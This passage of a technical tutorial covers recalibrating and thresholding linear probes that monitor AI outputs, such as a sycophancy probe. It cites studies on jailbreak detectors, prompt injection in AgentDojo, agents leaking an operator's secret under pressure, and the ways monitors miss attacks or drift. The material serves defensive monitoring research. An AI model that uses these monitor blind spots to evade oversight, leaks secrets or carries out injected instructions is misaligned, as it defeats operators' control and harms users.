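The company can correct the probe's probabilities without changing its direction, a step called recalibration. It scores a calibration set of labelled replies that it did not use to fit the probe, then uses the scores and labels to fit a rule that converts each score into a new probability.

### Four ways to convert a score

In the table, s is the old score and p the old probability.

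| Method | New probability | Fitted numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | sigmoid(s / T) | 1 |
| Platt scaling | sigmoid(m·s + c) | 2 |
| Beta calibration | sigmoid(a·log p − b·log(1 − p) + c) | 3 |
| Isotonic regression | A rising step function of s | One per step |

Platt scaling is a logistic regression with the score as its only input. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used the same kind of regression to measure how far probabilities are off, and Platt scaling uses it to correct them. In John Platt's original version from 1999, the fit takes three steps:

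1. Compute the probe's score for every reply in the calibration set.
2. Soften the labels. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative replies, the target is (n₊ + 1)/(n₊ + 2) for a positive reply and 1/(n₋ + 2) for a negative one.
3. Find the slope m and the intercept c that minimise the average logistic loss against these targets.

With 100 replies in each class, the softened targets are 0.990 and 0.0098. They keep the slope finite when a single threshold separates the two classes perfectly, which can easily happen in a small calibration set.

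Suppose the fit gives a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0. A reply with a probability of 0.99 has a score of log(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.60. Halving the score gives 2.30, so the new probability is about 0.91. A positive slope never changes the order of the replies, so the AUROC stays the same. The corrected probe is still linear, because the company can multiply w and b by the slope and then add the intercept to b.

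Estimating the slope and intercept takes little data, but the estimates still have some error. Suppose a probe ranks replies about as well as the company's, is already perfectly calibrated and has normally distributed scores in each class, so that the correct slope is 1 and the correct intercept is 0. With 200 calibration replies, the fitted slope would typically be off by about 0.14 and the intercept by about 0.25.

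Temperature scaling fits only the slope. A temperature of 2 has the same effect as a slope of 0.5. The method suits a probe whose probabilities are too close to 0 and 1, but it can't correct probabilities that are all too high, because a probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the temperature.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the best-fitting step function of this kind:

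1. Sort the calibration replies by score, and give each a value of 1 or 0 according to its label.
2. If a reply has a higher value than the next one, merge the two into a block and give both their average.
3. Keep merging neighbouring blocks until the values never fall.

Suppose six replies, in order of score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The second reply's value is higher than the third's, so the two merge into a block with their average value, 0.5. That is still higher than the fourth reply's 0, so the fourth reply joins the block and the average falls to 1/3. The final values are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1.

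The two highest-scoring replies now have a probability of exactly 1, based on only two examples. Even a step fitted to ten replies has a standard error of up to 0.16. According to scikit-learn's documentation, isotonic regression tends to overfit with far fewer than 1,000 calibration examples. It also gives all replies on the same step the same probability, and these ties can change the AUROC slightly.

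Beta calibration is more flexible than Platt scaling but still has a fixed functional form. If a and b are equal, it reduces to Platt scaling, because the score equals log p − log(1 − p). If they differ, it corrects one end of the scale more than the other. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91 while 0.01 stays at 0.01. This would suit a probe that is overconfident only when it predicts sycophancy.

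### Why the calibration set must be separate

A probe's scores look better on its training replies than on new ones. If the company fitted the slope and intercept on its 1,000 training replies, with ordinary labels, a probe trained without a penalty would get a slope of exactly 1 and an intercept of 0, because its weights and bias already minimise the loss on those replies. Platt scaling would then leave the probabilities unchanged, however overconfident the probe was on new replies.

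An L2 penalty makes the mistake worse. It keeps the weights smaller than those that minimise the training loss, so Platt scaling would fit a slope above 1. This would undo part of the shrinkage and make the probabilities more extreme.

The company also needs further replies to measure the result, because isotonic regression always has an ECE of exactly 0 on the calibration set it was fitted to. It sets the value of each step to the share of positives among the replies in that step.

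A developer who can't spare any replies for calibration can use cross-fitting. In five-fold cross-validation, every training reply gets a score from a probe that was not trained on it. The developer fits the slope and intercept of Platt scaling on all these scores, then trains the final probe on the full training set and applies the same slope and intercept to its scores.

This would give the company 1,000 calibration scores without any new labels. The correction would be slightly too strong, because each of the five temporary probes is trained on only 800 replies, or eight per component instead of ten, which makes it somewhat more overconfident than the final probe. The company has 200 validation replies that it has not yet used for any decision, so it fits Platt scaling on those instead.

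### Adjusting for the base rate

The validation replies are half sycophantic, like the training replies, so Platt scaling calibrates the probe for a population that doesn't exist. A further correction replaces the base rate of the calibration data with that of real use. If π is the share of positives in the calibration data and π′ the share in real use, then

new score = s + log(π′/(1 − π′)) − log(π/(1 − π))

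When the base rate changes from 50% to 2%, this correction subtracts 3.89 from every score, which is the amount that training on balanced data had added. A calibrated probability of 0.90 has a score of 2.20. Subtracting 3.89 gives −1.69, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.16.

The correction has to come after Platt scaling. If the slope should be 0.5 and the company skips Platt scaling, a reply with a raw probability of 0.99 ends up at 0.67. Applying Platt scaling and then the correction gives 0.17.

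The correction also requires an accurate base rate. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of 0.90 would become 0.08, and at 4% it would become 0.27. A random sample of 500 real replies would contain about 10 sycophantic ones, give or take 3, which gives an estimated rate of 2%, give or take about 0.6 percentage points.

The formula assumes label shift, meaning that the share of each class differs between training and real use but the examples within each class look the same. Afrin and Shihab distinguish this from covariate shift, in which the mix of texts changes but a given text is as likely as before to be positive. Label shift may not hold for the company. If it chose honest training replies that closely resemble the sycophantic ones, most real honest replies may score lower than those. A high score would then be stronger evidence of sycophancy in real use than in training, and 0.16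 would be too low. If real flattery is subtler than the training examples, fewer sycophantic replies will reach a high score, and 0.16 could be too high.

### Medical answers in four writing styles

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto measured how recalibration affects linear probes on language models. The probes predict whether an answer to a medical exam question is correct. They took 500 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four styles. They trained the probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100. They used two models from Google's Gemma family, one Qwen and one Llama, with 2 to 8 billion parameters each.

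The calibration test used half of the held-out texts, about 100, to fit Platt scaling and isotonic regression, and the other half to measure the ECE. The table shows averages over the four models.

| Writing style | Raw ECE | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient's own words | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical notes | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
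| Casual internet language | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

The raw probabilities were poor even for textbook prose. A likely reason is that the probes had 800 training texts for 2,304 to 4,096 dimensions, so the two classes were probably separable and many probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

Mishra and colleagues think isotonic regression did worse because it overfitted the small calibration set. That can't be the whole explanation if they refitted it for each style, because it did almost as well as Platt scaling on textbook prose with equally few texts. Their description doesn't make clear whether they did. If they fitted both methods on textbook prose alone, isotonic regression's step function may have transferred badly to other styles. They also describe Platt scaling as having one parameter, so their version may have lacked an intercept.

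After Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style still had an ECE above 0.05, the researchers' limit for good calibration. That limit is too strict for 100 test texts, because even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.10 if its predictions were spread evenly over ten bins. The result for textbook prose is therefore compatible with good calibration, while the averages for patients' words and casual language suggest that some real calibration error remained.

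A single conversion rule is unlikely to work for every style. For the Llama model, the probability threshold that best separated correct from incorrect answers was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' words, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for casual language. The researchers found these thresholds on the test texts, so some of the variation is due to chance, but the scores clearly shifted in different directions for different styles.

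Recalibration also leaves errors of ranking in place. For one statistics question, the Llama probe gave the wrong answer a probability of 1.000 of being correct and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling moved these to 0.795 and 0.249, which is less confident but still the wrong way round. The average AUROC on textbook prose was 0.775, and it fell whenever the test data differed from the training data:

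- by 0.095 on the other three writing styles
- by 0.031 on medical specialties left out of training
- by 0.12 on MMLU-medical, a set of questions from another source
- by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions

On MedMCQA, the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.60. Perfect calibration there would mean predicting something close to 50% for almost every answer.

### Probes and the model's own confidence

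A developer can also ask the model how confident it is that an answer is correct. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* compares this stated confidence with the output of probes that predict whether a forecast will come true, without recalibrating either.

| Model | Probe | ECE of the probe | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | Covariance | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Linear, mean pooling | 0.054 | 0.287 |
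| GLM-4.5-Air | Attention | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The probes were better calibrated than the stated confidence on all three models, but they had the advantage of labelled training data, which the stated confidence did not use. On the two GLM models, each probe learned from 11,835 labelled forecasts. Using some of those forecasts to Platt-scale the stated confidence might have closed much of the gap.

An experiment on maths problems in the same paper is a fairer comparison because it recalibrates the model's confidence with isotonic regression. On an ordinary Qwen3-8B, the probe still had the lower ECE, at 0.083 against 0.270 for confidence based on token probabilities. On a version trained to state calibrated confidence, the recalibrated statements had a slightly lower ECE than the probe, at 0.125 against 0.143, but the probe ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for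 the best alternative.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) applied Platt scaling and isotonic regression to confidence signals from Claude Sonnet and Gemini, such as stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers. The ECE fell when all datasets were pooled, but stayed at 0.14 to 0.18 within single datasets. Pooling can lower the ECE because probabilities that are too high in one dataset cancel out those that are too low in another, although smaller samples also raise the ECE by chance. The rescaled confidence was not necessarily better at picking out the models' mistakes, which is expected because both methods preserve the ranking.

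### After a change of language

Paganelli and colleagues selected the penalty and layer for their multilingual success probes by Brier score, which takes calibration into account, but the probes were still less well calibrated in languages they had not been trained on. Probes trained on 2,100 English prompts had an average ECE of 0.095 in nine other languages. Probes trained on the same number of prompts spread over ten languages averaged 0.038, close to the 0.032 of probes trained entirely in the test language.

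The researchers then tried to repair English-trained probes with Platt scaling, fitted on labelled problems in the nine languages. The probes all take Qwen3-4B's activations as input, and each predicts the success of one of eight models. Recalibration lowered the ECE of seven probes and slightly raised that of the eighth. The average ECE fell from 0.128 to 0.084, compared with 0.040 for multilingual training. For the probe that predicts Qwen3-4B's own success, ECE fell only from 0.125 to 0.099.

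One reason is that each probe had a single slope and intercept for nine languages. Qwen3-4B solves 63% of the problems in Chinese but only 14.5% in Swahili, so the same score can correspond to very different success rates. A separate intercept for each language would probably have helped, but it would not have closed the whole gap, because multilingual training also improved the ranking. When the researchers used the probes to send each problem to a suitable model, recalibration recovered only 26% of the benefit of multilingual training.

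### After a change of data

The largest calibration failure is that of Ben-Ami and colleagues' probe, which predicts whether a video has already shown the evidence needed to answer a question. The probe had an ECE of 0.81 on OVO-Bench, a benchmark not used in its training. The evidence had appeared in only 13% of the video clips, but the probe gave 99.3% of them a probability above 0.5. Its AUROC was still 0.748, compared with 0.832 for a probe trained on OVO-Bench.

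The different base rate explains only part of this error, so the scores must also have shifted for other reasons. In the training data, 68.8% of the clips contained the evidence. Correcting for a fall to 13% would lower the average prediction from 0.94 to about 0.51, still far above the true share.

Ben-Ami and colleagues next refitted only the intercept, using labels from eight randomly chosen videos, and repeated this 200 times. The table shows the average accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 on four datasets.

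| Dataset | Clips with evidence | Before | After refitting | Always answering "no evidence yet" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVO-Bench | 13% | 13.8% | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| Fine-grained Action | 27% | 57.6% | 72.8% | 72.7% |
| NExT-GQA | 20% | 67.4% | 80.1% | 80.3% |
| ActivityNet | 19% | 47.2% | 81.0% | 81.5% |

Refitting the intercept on eight videos removed nearly all of the damage, but the refitted probe was no more accurate than a rule that ignores the video (last column). The probe is useful for ranking clips, which accuracy at one threshold hardly reflects when positives are rare. OVO-Bench has about 93 labelled clips per video, so the intercept was fitted to roughly 750 labels. On five datasets with equal classes, where the original threshold was already nearly right, refitting on eight videos reduced accuracy.

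Recalibrating a probe on its training source does not prepare it for data from other sources. Sharma and Tapadiva found that their probes on blood-cell images had an ECE of 0.004 on images from the training source and 0.35 on images from other sources. A temperature fitted on the training source lowered the second figure only to 0.32, because the probes were already well calibrated on that source. A temperature fitted on images from the other sources lowered it to 0.07, but this used labels that a hospital would not normally have.

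Refitting a single temperature does not always work so well. *VERDICT* (2026), which deals with confidence scores for data extracted from documents, fits a temperature on 100 labelled examples from each new setting. The ECE fell by 0.004 to 0.159 across the eight settings, but remained between 0.069 and 0.354, compared with 0.026 to 0.053 on familiar data.

### Repair with and without labels

Since labels cost money, researchers have tried to estimate a new base rate from unlabelled data. A common approach uses the probe's error rates from testing. If the probe flags a share q of the new replies, then

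estimated base rate = (q − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

At the company's true and false positive rates of 80% and 5%, the probe would flag 6.5% of real replies, and the formula would correctly estimate that (0.065 − 0.05)/0.75 = 2% are sycophantic. If a new system prompt raised the false positive rate to 7% without making the model more sycophantic, the probe would flag about 8.5% of replies and the formula would give 4.6%. The company would conclude that sycophancy had more than doubled, and the base-rate correction would then raise every probability.

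Sharma and Tapadiva tried a method of this kind, and it lowered the F1 score in all 18 combinations of image source and class shares, by 0.035 on average. They attribute the drop to the method correcting the class shares but not the shift in the activations.

Another method starts with a guess for the base rate, corrects the probabilities to match, takes their average as the next guess and repeats. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) applies it to a detector of alignment failures. The median F1 score over the benchmarks was 0.571 or 0.690, depending on the starting guess, while the best possible thresholds would have given 0.849. Ten labelled examples per benchmark were enough to recover most of what the detector lost by using a fixed threshold.

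The company would learn almost nothing from ten random labels, because most samples of that size would contain no sycophantic reply. It can find more sycophantic replies with the same number of labels by choosing more replies that the probe flags. Of 10,000 real replies, the probe flags about 650, of which 160 are sycophantic. Of the other 9,350, 40 are sycophantic. A random sample of 400 replies would contain about 8 sycophantic ones, whereas a sample of 200 flagged and 200 unflagged replies would contain about 50.

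The company then has to weight each labelled reply by the number of replies it represents, which is 3.25 for a flagged reply and 46.75 for an unflagged one. Without these weights, the fitted probabilities would be far too high. One wrong label among the unflagged replies now counts about as much as 14 among the flagged ones, so the company has two people check any unflagged reply that looks sycophantic. It refits the intercept on the weighted sample but keeps the slope from the validation set, because 50 sycophantic replies among the flagged ones and one or two among the unflagged are too few to estimate reliably how steeply the probability should rise.

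## From a probability to an alarm

The company must choose the probability above which a reply raises an alarm. It can work out this threshold from how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case, or from the share of false alarms it can tolerate.

### A threshold from costs

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the threshold by comparing expected costs. Let C_FP be the cost of flagging an honest reply and C_FN the cost of missing a sycophantic one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. For a reply with a calibrated probability p:

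- Flagging it costs (1 − p)·C_FP on average.
- Letting it through costs p·C_FN on average.

Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p)·C_FP < p·C_FN, which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If they are equal, the threshold is 0.5.

In practice, correct decisions also cost money. Suppose a reviewer checks each flagged reply for $1, and a sycophantic reply that nobody reviews does $20 of damage. Catching a sycophantic reply then saves only $19, because the company still pays the reviewer. Elkan's general formula uses the extra cost of each error compared with the correct decision for the same kind of reply, so C_FP = 1 and C_FN = 20 − 1 = 19. The threshold is 1/(1 + 19) = 1/20, so the company should flag any reply that is more than 5% likely to be sycophantic.

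This rule needs probabilities that are calibrated for real traffic. If the company applied the 5% threshold before correcting for the base rate, it would flag every reply with a true probability above about 0.1%.

When the probabilities are wrong but the ranking is good, a developer can try many thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one whose errors do the least total harm. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, call this empirical thresholding. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds in a similar way, counting the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the share of attacks missed. A missed attack still counts for more than a false alarm, because the weights apply to rates and attacks are rare. If 1 in 1,000 prompts were an attack, one missed attack would count as much as about 100 false alarms.

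### A threshold from a false positive budget

An operator who can't say how bad a missed case is may still know how many false alarms the reviewers can handle. The company could decide to flag at most 1% of honest replies. It would then score a sample of honest replies and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceed. Setting the threshold this way doesn't require probabilities or sycophantic examples, but the company still needs sycophantic examples to find out how many the threshold catches.

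With a small sample, the true false positive rate can be well above the budget. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, derives how many negatives a developer needs. Suppose the company uses the highest score among m honest replies as its threshold, and let v be the score that exactly 5% of all honest replies exceed. The threshold is too low only if all m replies scored below v, which has a probability of 0.95^m. To keep this risk to 5%, the company needs

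0.95^m ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4

Certifying with 95% confidence that a threshold's false-positive rate is at most 5% therefore requires at least 59 independent negatives. A 10% limit requires 29, and a 1% limit requires 299. The rule comes from earlier statistical work, including *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016). With more negatives, the developer can use a lower threshold and catch more cases. With 100 negatives, the developer can set the threshold at the second-highest score for a 5% limit, or at the fifth-highest for a 10% limit.

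Honest replies are easy to find in real traffic. A random sample of 1,000 replies contains about 980 of them, and by the same calculation the company can then use the fifth-highest honest score for a 1% budget. To find that score, it only has to label replies from the highest score down until it has found five honest ones. With about 20 sycophantic replies in the sample, this takes at most about 25 labels.

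### How many alarms are right

When the behaviour is rare, most alarms can be false, as with the labels of the judge that searched 25,000 real replies. The share of flags that are right, called precision, is

precision = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π))

where π is the base rate and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The table applies this to 10,000 replies and a better probe than the company's, with 90% detection and 1% false positives.

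| Base rate | Sycophantic replies flagged | Honest replies flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 of 5,000 | 50 of 5,000 | 99% |
| 2% | 180 of 200 | 98 of 9,800 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 9 of 10 | 100 of 9,990 | 8% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, catching every sycophantic reply would raise precision only to 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%.

Whether 8% is acceptable depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed sycophantic replies. If each review costs $1 and each missed sycophantic reply does $20 of damage, the 109 reviews in the last row cost $109 and prevent $180 of damage. If a flag blocks the reply instead of sending it for review, 100 users lose an honest answer for every 9 sycophantic replies stopped.

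### What the AUROC leaves out

The AUROC averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% has only a hundredth of the weight. A probe that detects no positives at false positive rates below 1% and all of them at higher rates would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

More ordinary probes also catch far fewer positive cases at strict thresholds. The company's probe catches 80% of sycophantic replies at a false positive rate of 5%. If its scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, its AUROC is 0.96, but it catches only 56% at a false positive rate of 1%. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of positive cases at a 1% false positive rate.

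Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC can therefore be a mistake. Gao retrained a probe that predicts refusals, using an objective that covers only false positive rates up to 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but with the threshold set for a 10% false positive rate, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms became rarer. When Gao did the same for a 5% rate, detection fell from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao had seen the test results before trying this, so the experiment supports the claim that AUROC and detection can move in opposite directions more strongly than the claim that the new objective is an improvement.

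### When one task gets many checks

An operator often cares about false alarms per conversation or task, which add up over repeated checks as they do over the tokens of a long text. At a false positive rate of 5% per independent check, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% in ten checks and 64% in twenty. If the checks are not independent, the chance over ten checks can range from 5%, if the false alarms always occur together, to 50%, if no two ever occur together.

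Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured this for AI agents under pressure to leak information. One agent holds a secret, such as an access token, that its operator has told it never to share. A second agent asks for it over up to 20 rounds, and the first often refuses several times before giving in. Each call is one request to the model and ends in a reply or the use of a tool. Before each call, a linear probe on Qwen3-32B reads the last token of the prompt. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in control episodes, where the second agent never asks for the secret.

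In the test episodes, the probe caught 31 of the 38 leaking calls (82%) and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent never gave in. Only 24% of its flags were real leaks. A language model that read the text but was not trained on these labels caught 26% of the leaking calls at a similar flag rate. A classifier trained on word counts came much closer to the probe, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with the probe's 0.98.

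The 5.5% is a manageable workload if each flag sends one call to review, but if a flag stops the agent, the same threshold would have stopped 59% of the episodes in which the agent kept the secret. These episodes had a median of 23 checked calls, so independent flags at a 5% rate would have stopped about 69% of them. The actual figure was lower because the flags clustered within episodes, but it is still far too high.

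A stricter threshold that stopped only 2 of the 51 harmless episodes caught 10 of the 38 leaking ones (26%). Raghav chose this threshold on the test episodes to show the trade-off, so an operator should expect somewhat worse results. When Raghav set a per-episode threshold on the probe's training episodes, it flagged 29% of the harmless test episodes rather than the intended 5%. Like calibration, a threshold needs to be set on examples that the probe has not been fitted to.

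When the agent had just read the secret, the probe flagged 98% of forbidden leaks but also 97% of disclosures that the operator allowed. In a workplace where agents are sometimes allowed to share such secrets, precision would be lower than 24%.

### Certified thresholds in four tests

Gao applied certified thresholds to four monitoring tasks. The first uses McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data, and the second predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request. The other two involve agents based on Qwen2.5-7B. In AgentDojo, a tool returns text with a planted instruction, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry it out. In ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicts whether a web-browsing agent will fail its task. The table shows monitors that use only activations.

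| Task | Negatives used for the threshold | AUROC | Detected, 5% budget | Detected, 10% budget | False alarms, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 69 | 0.945 | 50.0% | 64.6% | 2.0% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 71.9% | 77.8% | 8.7% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 100 | 0.803 | 5.3% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, mean activation | 100 | 0.922 (single attempts) | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
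| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

Two of the tasks had too few negatives to set a good threshold. For high-stakes messages, Gao had only 69 negatives and had to use the highest score as the threshold for the 5% false-alarm budget. This threshold flagged only 1% of the low-stakes messages, so the probe missed high-stakes messages it could have caught within the budget. For the web agent, 23 negatives were too few even for a 10% budget, so Gao set no threshold. Gao rightly does not count the resulting lack of false alarms as a success.

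The AgentDojo result shows that a monitor with a high AUROC can still fail as an alarm. Gao ran each test case up to ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if any safe attempt crossed the threshold, and as a detection if any unsafe attempt did. Of the cases, 75 had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 had both. The monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% setting it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt.

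Part of this gap arises because the 0.92 comes from comparing single attempts, while the threshold has to allow for the highest score among up to ten safe attempts. The last-token monitor detected 2 of the 38 cases. A text-only monitor also detected 2, so the activations offered no clear advantage here.

At the 10% setting, the last-token monitor raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases (18.7%). The text monitor and a monitor combining text and activations each raised them in 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been only about 0.2%. The certificate's mathematics was sound, but its assumption of one unchanged population apparently failed, as the two sets used different user tasks. The pooled rates also hid how unevenly false alarms were spread across tasks. At the 5% setting, both of the text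 monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the messaging app Slack.

Gao had decided beforehand that the AgentDojo test needed at least 40 positive cases, but it had only 38. Zero detections in 38 cases is still compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. The experiment also covers only one attack and one layer of one model, and counting ten attempts together makes sense only for a system that retries its tasks.

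### Thresholds on real users' prompts

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) also focus mainly on a shift between calibration and use. They tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then counted false alarms on harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages. One detector, which compares each prompt with stored harmless and malicious examples at every layer, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model.

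Their linear probe had the same problem. The table shows its false alarms with the Dolly threshold, and its average detection over twelve kinds of attack before and after they reset the threshold on real users' prompts.

| Model | False alarms, Dolly threshold | Detected, Dolly threshold | Detected, reset to 5% | Detected, reset to 1% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% | 0.950 |
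| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% | 0.938 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% | 0.881 |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% | 0.889 |

With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could have raised the false positive rate to about 9%, but not to these levels. The probe's training data included other Dolly prompts as harmless examples, so new Dolly prompts received especially low scores, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. Resetting the threshold brought the false positive rate back to roughly 5%, and the drop in detection shows how much of the original performance had depended on exceeding the allowed false positive rate.

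The averages also don't show that the probe misses some kinds of attack completely. On Vicuna, the probe had an AUROC of 0.885 for attacks that add an optimised string of characters to the request, but it caught none of them at the 5% setting. On Llama-2, the detector based on stored examples caught 11% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%, because their scores were bunched just below the first threshold. An attacker can choose the kind of attack that works, so the average detection rate overstates the protection.

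The same can happen to monitors that read text. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a guardrail whose threshold flagged none of 192 harmless calibration replies. If those replies had been independent and typical, the false positive rate would very probably have been below 1.6%. On new tasks with different request templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% of harmless replies from one model and 35.9% from another.

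### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A probe does not have to settle every case. In a two-stage cascade, it clears replies below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and passes the rest to a language model. The costs determine where the two thresholds belong. Say that a check by the language model costs $0.10 and is always right, and that the company sends the replies it confirms to the $1 reviewer:

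- Letting the reply through costs 20p on average.
- Sending it straight to the reviewer costs 1.
- Asking the language model first costs 0.10 + p.

The third option has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 0.5% and 90%. This range is asymmetric around both 50% and the single threshold of 5%. It narrows if the language model makes mistakes.

Kramár and colleagues first tried a band extending equally far on either side of the probe's threshold, then varied the two ends separately. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though with wide error bars. Beyond the best point, passing on more prompts raised the error, presumably because Flash then replaced correct probe decisions with wrong ones.

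If the range of scores sent to the language model is badly placed, the model checks the wrong cases. McKenzie and colleagues' probe was imperfectly calibrated, so they sent the cases closest to the median score rather than those closest to 0.5, and averaged the probe's and the language model's scores for them. This worked well on their test sets, where half the cases were high-stakes and the median fell between the classes. In the company's traffic, 98% of replies are honest, so the median reply is an ordinary honest one. The same rule would send the language model obvious cases and leave the doubtful ones, near the top of the ranking, to the probe.

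Cascades with other first stages show similar failures. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), small models grade students' work and pass answers to a larger model when their confidence is low. The Gemini version cut costs by 81% but agreed less well with the reference grades than the large model alone, which the paper attributes to the small model's poorly calibrated confidence. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) includes a cascade that sent 56% of its decisions to the second model. It cost 8% more than using the second model for everything and was no more accurate. A probe costs almost nothing to run, so sending 56% of cases to a second model would still save money, but much less than sending 8%.

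The company could set a lenient threshold for its probe and have a language model check the replies the probe flags. At a false positive rate of 20%, the probe would catch 95% of sycophantic replies if the scores are normally distributed. Of 10,000 real replies, it would flag 190 sycophantic and 1,960 honest ones. A language model with 90% detection and 1% false positives would then flag 171 of those sycophantic replies and about 20 of the honest ones, so about 90% of the final flags would be right. Running the language model on all 10,000 replies would catch 180 sycophantic ones, but only 65% of its flags would be right and it would cost almost five times as much.

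The 90% figure assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If every honest reply that the language model wrongly flags also gets a high score from the probe, all 98 false alarms remain and precision is about 64%. Raghav found no benefit from requiring the probe and a text monitor to agree before stopping an agent. When at most one in twenty harmless episodes could be stopped, the best pairing caught 9 of the 38 leaking episodes and the probe alone caught 10. Raghav recommends a second stage that uses different information, such as a person or a check on the drafted reply before the agent sends it.

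Replies that the probe clears normally skip the second stage, so the company would not notice a new kind of flattery that scored low. The company therefore also sends the language model a small random sample of these replies and has people check any that the model flags.

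## What the probe may have learned instead of the behaviour

A better threshold cannot fix a probe that detects the wrong thing. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates this with a classifier for photographs of cows and camels. If every cow in the training data stands on grass and every camel on sand, the classifier can learn to recognise the ground, and it will then label a cow on a beach as a camel. More photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand would not reveal the mistake.

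A sycophancy probe could rely on many such shortcuts. The table lists the common ones, with a check for each.

| What the probe may detect | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Words that give the label away | Train a classifier on the text alone, or delete the words | The text classifier does about as well, or the probe's score collapses |
| Length or position | Train a classifier on those numbers alone | It does much better than chance |
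| Near-copies of training examples | Keep each scenario on one side of the split | The test score falls |
| Arbitrary patterns | Shuffle the labels, or set a control task | The probe still does well |
| Topic or format | Test on matched pairs | The AUROC falls |

### Words, length and position

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier that used only the frequencies of words and short word sequences was 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. Since word frequencies alone are enough for nearly the same accuracy, a probe's high accuracy on such a test is little evidence that it detects harm.

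Deleting the suspicious words is a more direct check than comparing scores, because two classifiers can score similarly while using different clues. *Probing is not enough* reports that the AUROC of a probe meant to detect whether a model is aware of being monitored fell from 1.00 to 0.50 when a single tag was removed from the prompt. Deleting a random passage of the same length made little difference, so the drop came from losing the tag's content rather than from the deletion itself. This check requires rerunning the language model on the shortened text, because attention may have carried the tag's content into later activations in the original run.

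The results of deleting phrases are harder to interpret for sycophancy, because phrases such as "what a brilliant plan" may let the probe predict the label but are also part of the behaviour.

The probe may also have learned reply length. Suppose the company's sycophantic replies average 200 tokens and its honest ones 260, with a standard deviation of 60 in each class. If the lengths are normally distributed, ranking replies by shortness alone gives an AUROC of 0.76. The company should also compare the probe's scores on sycophantic and honest replies of similar length.

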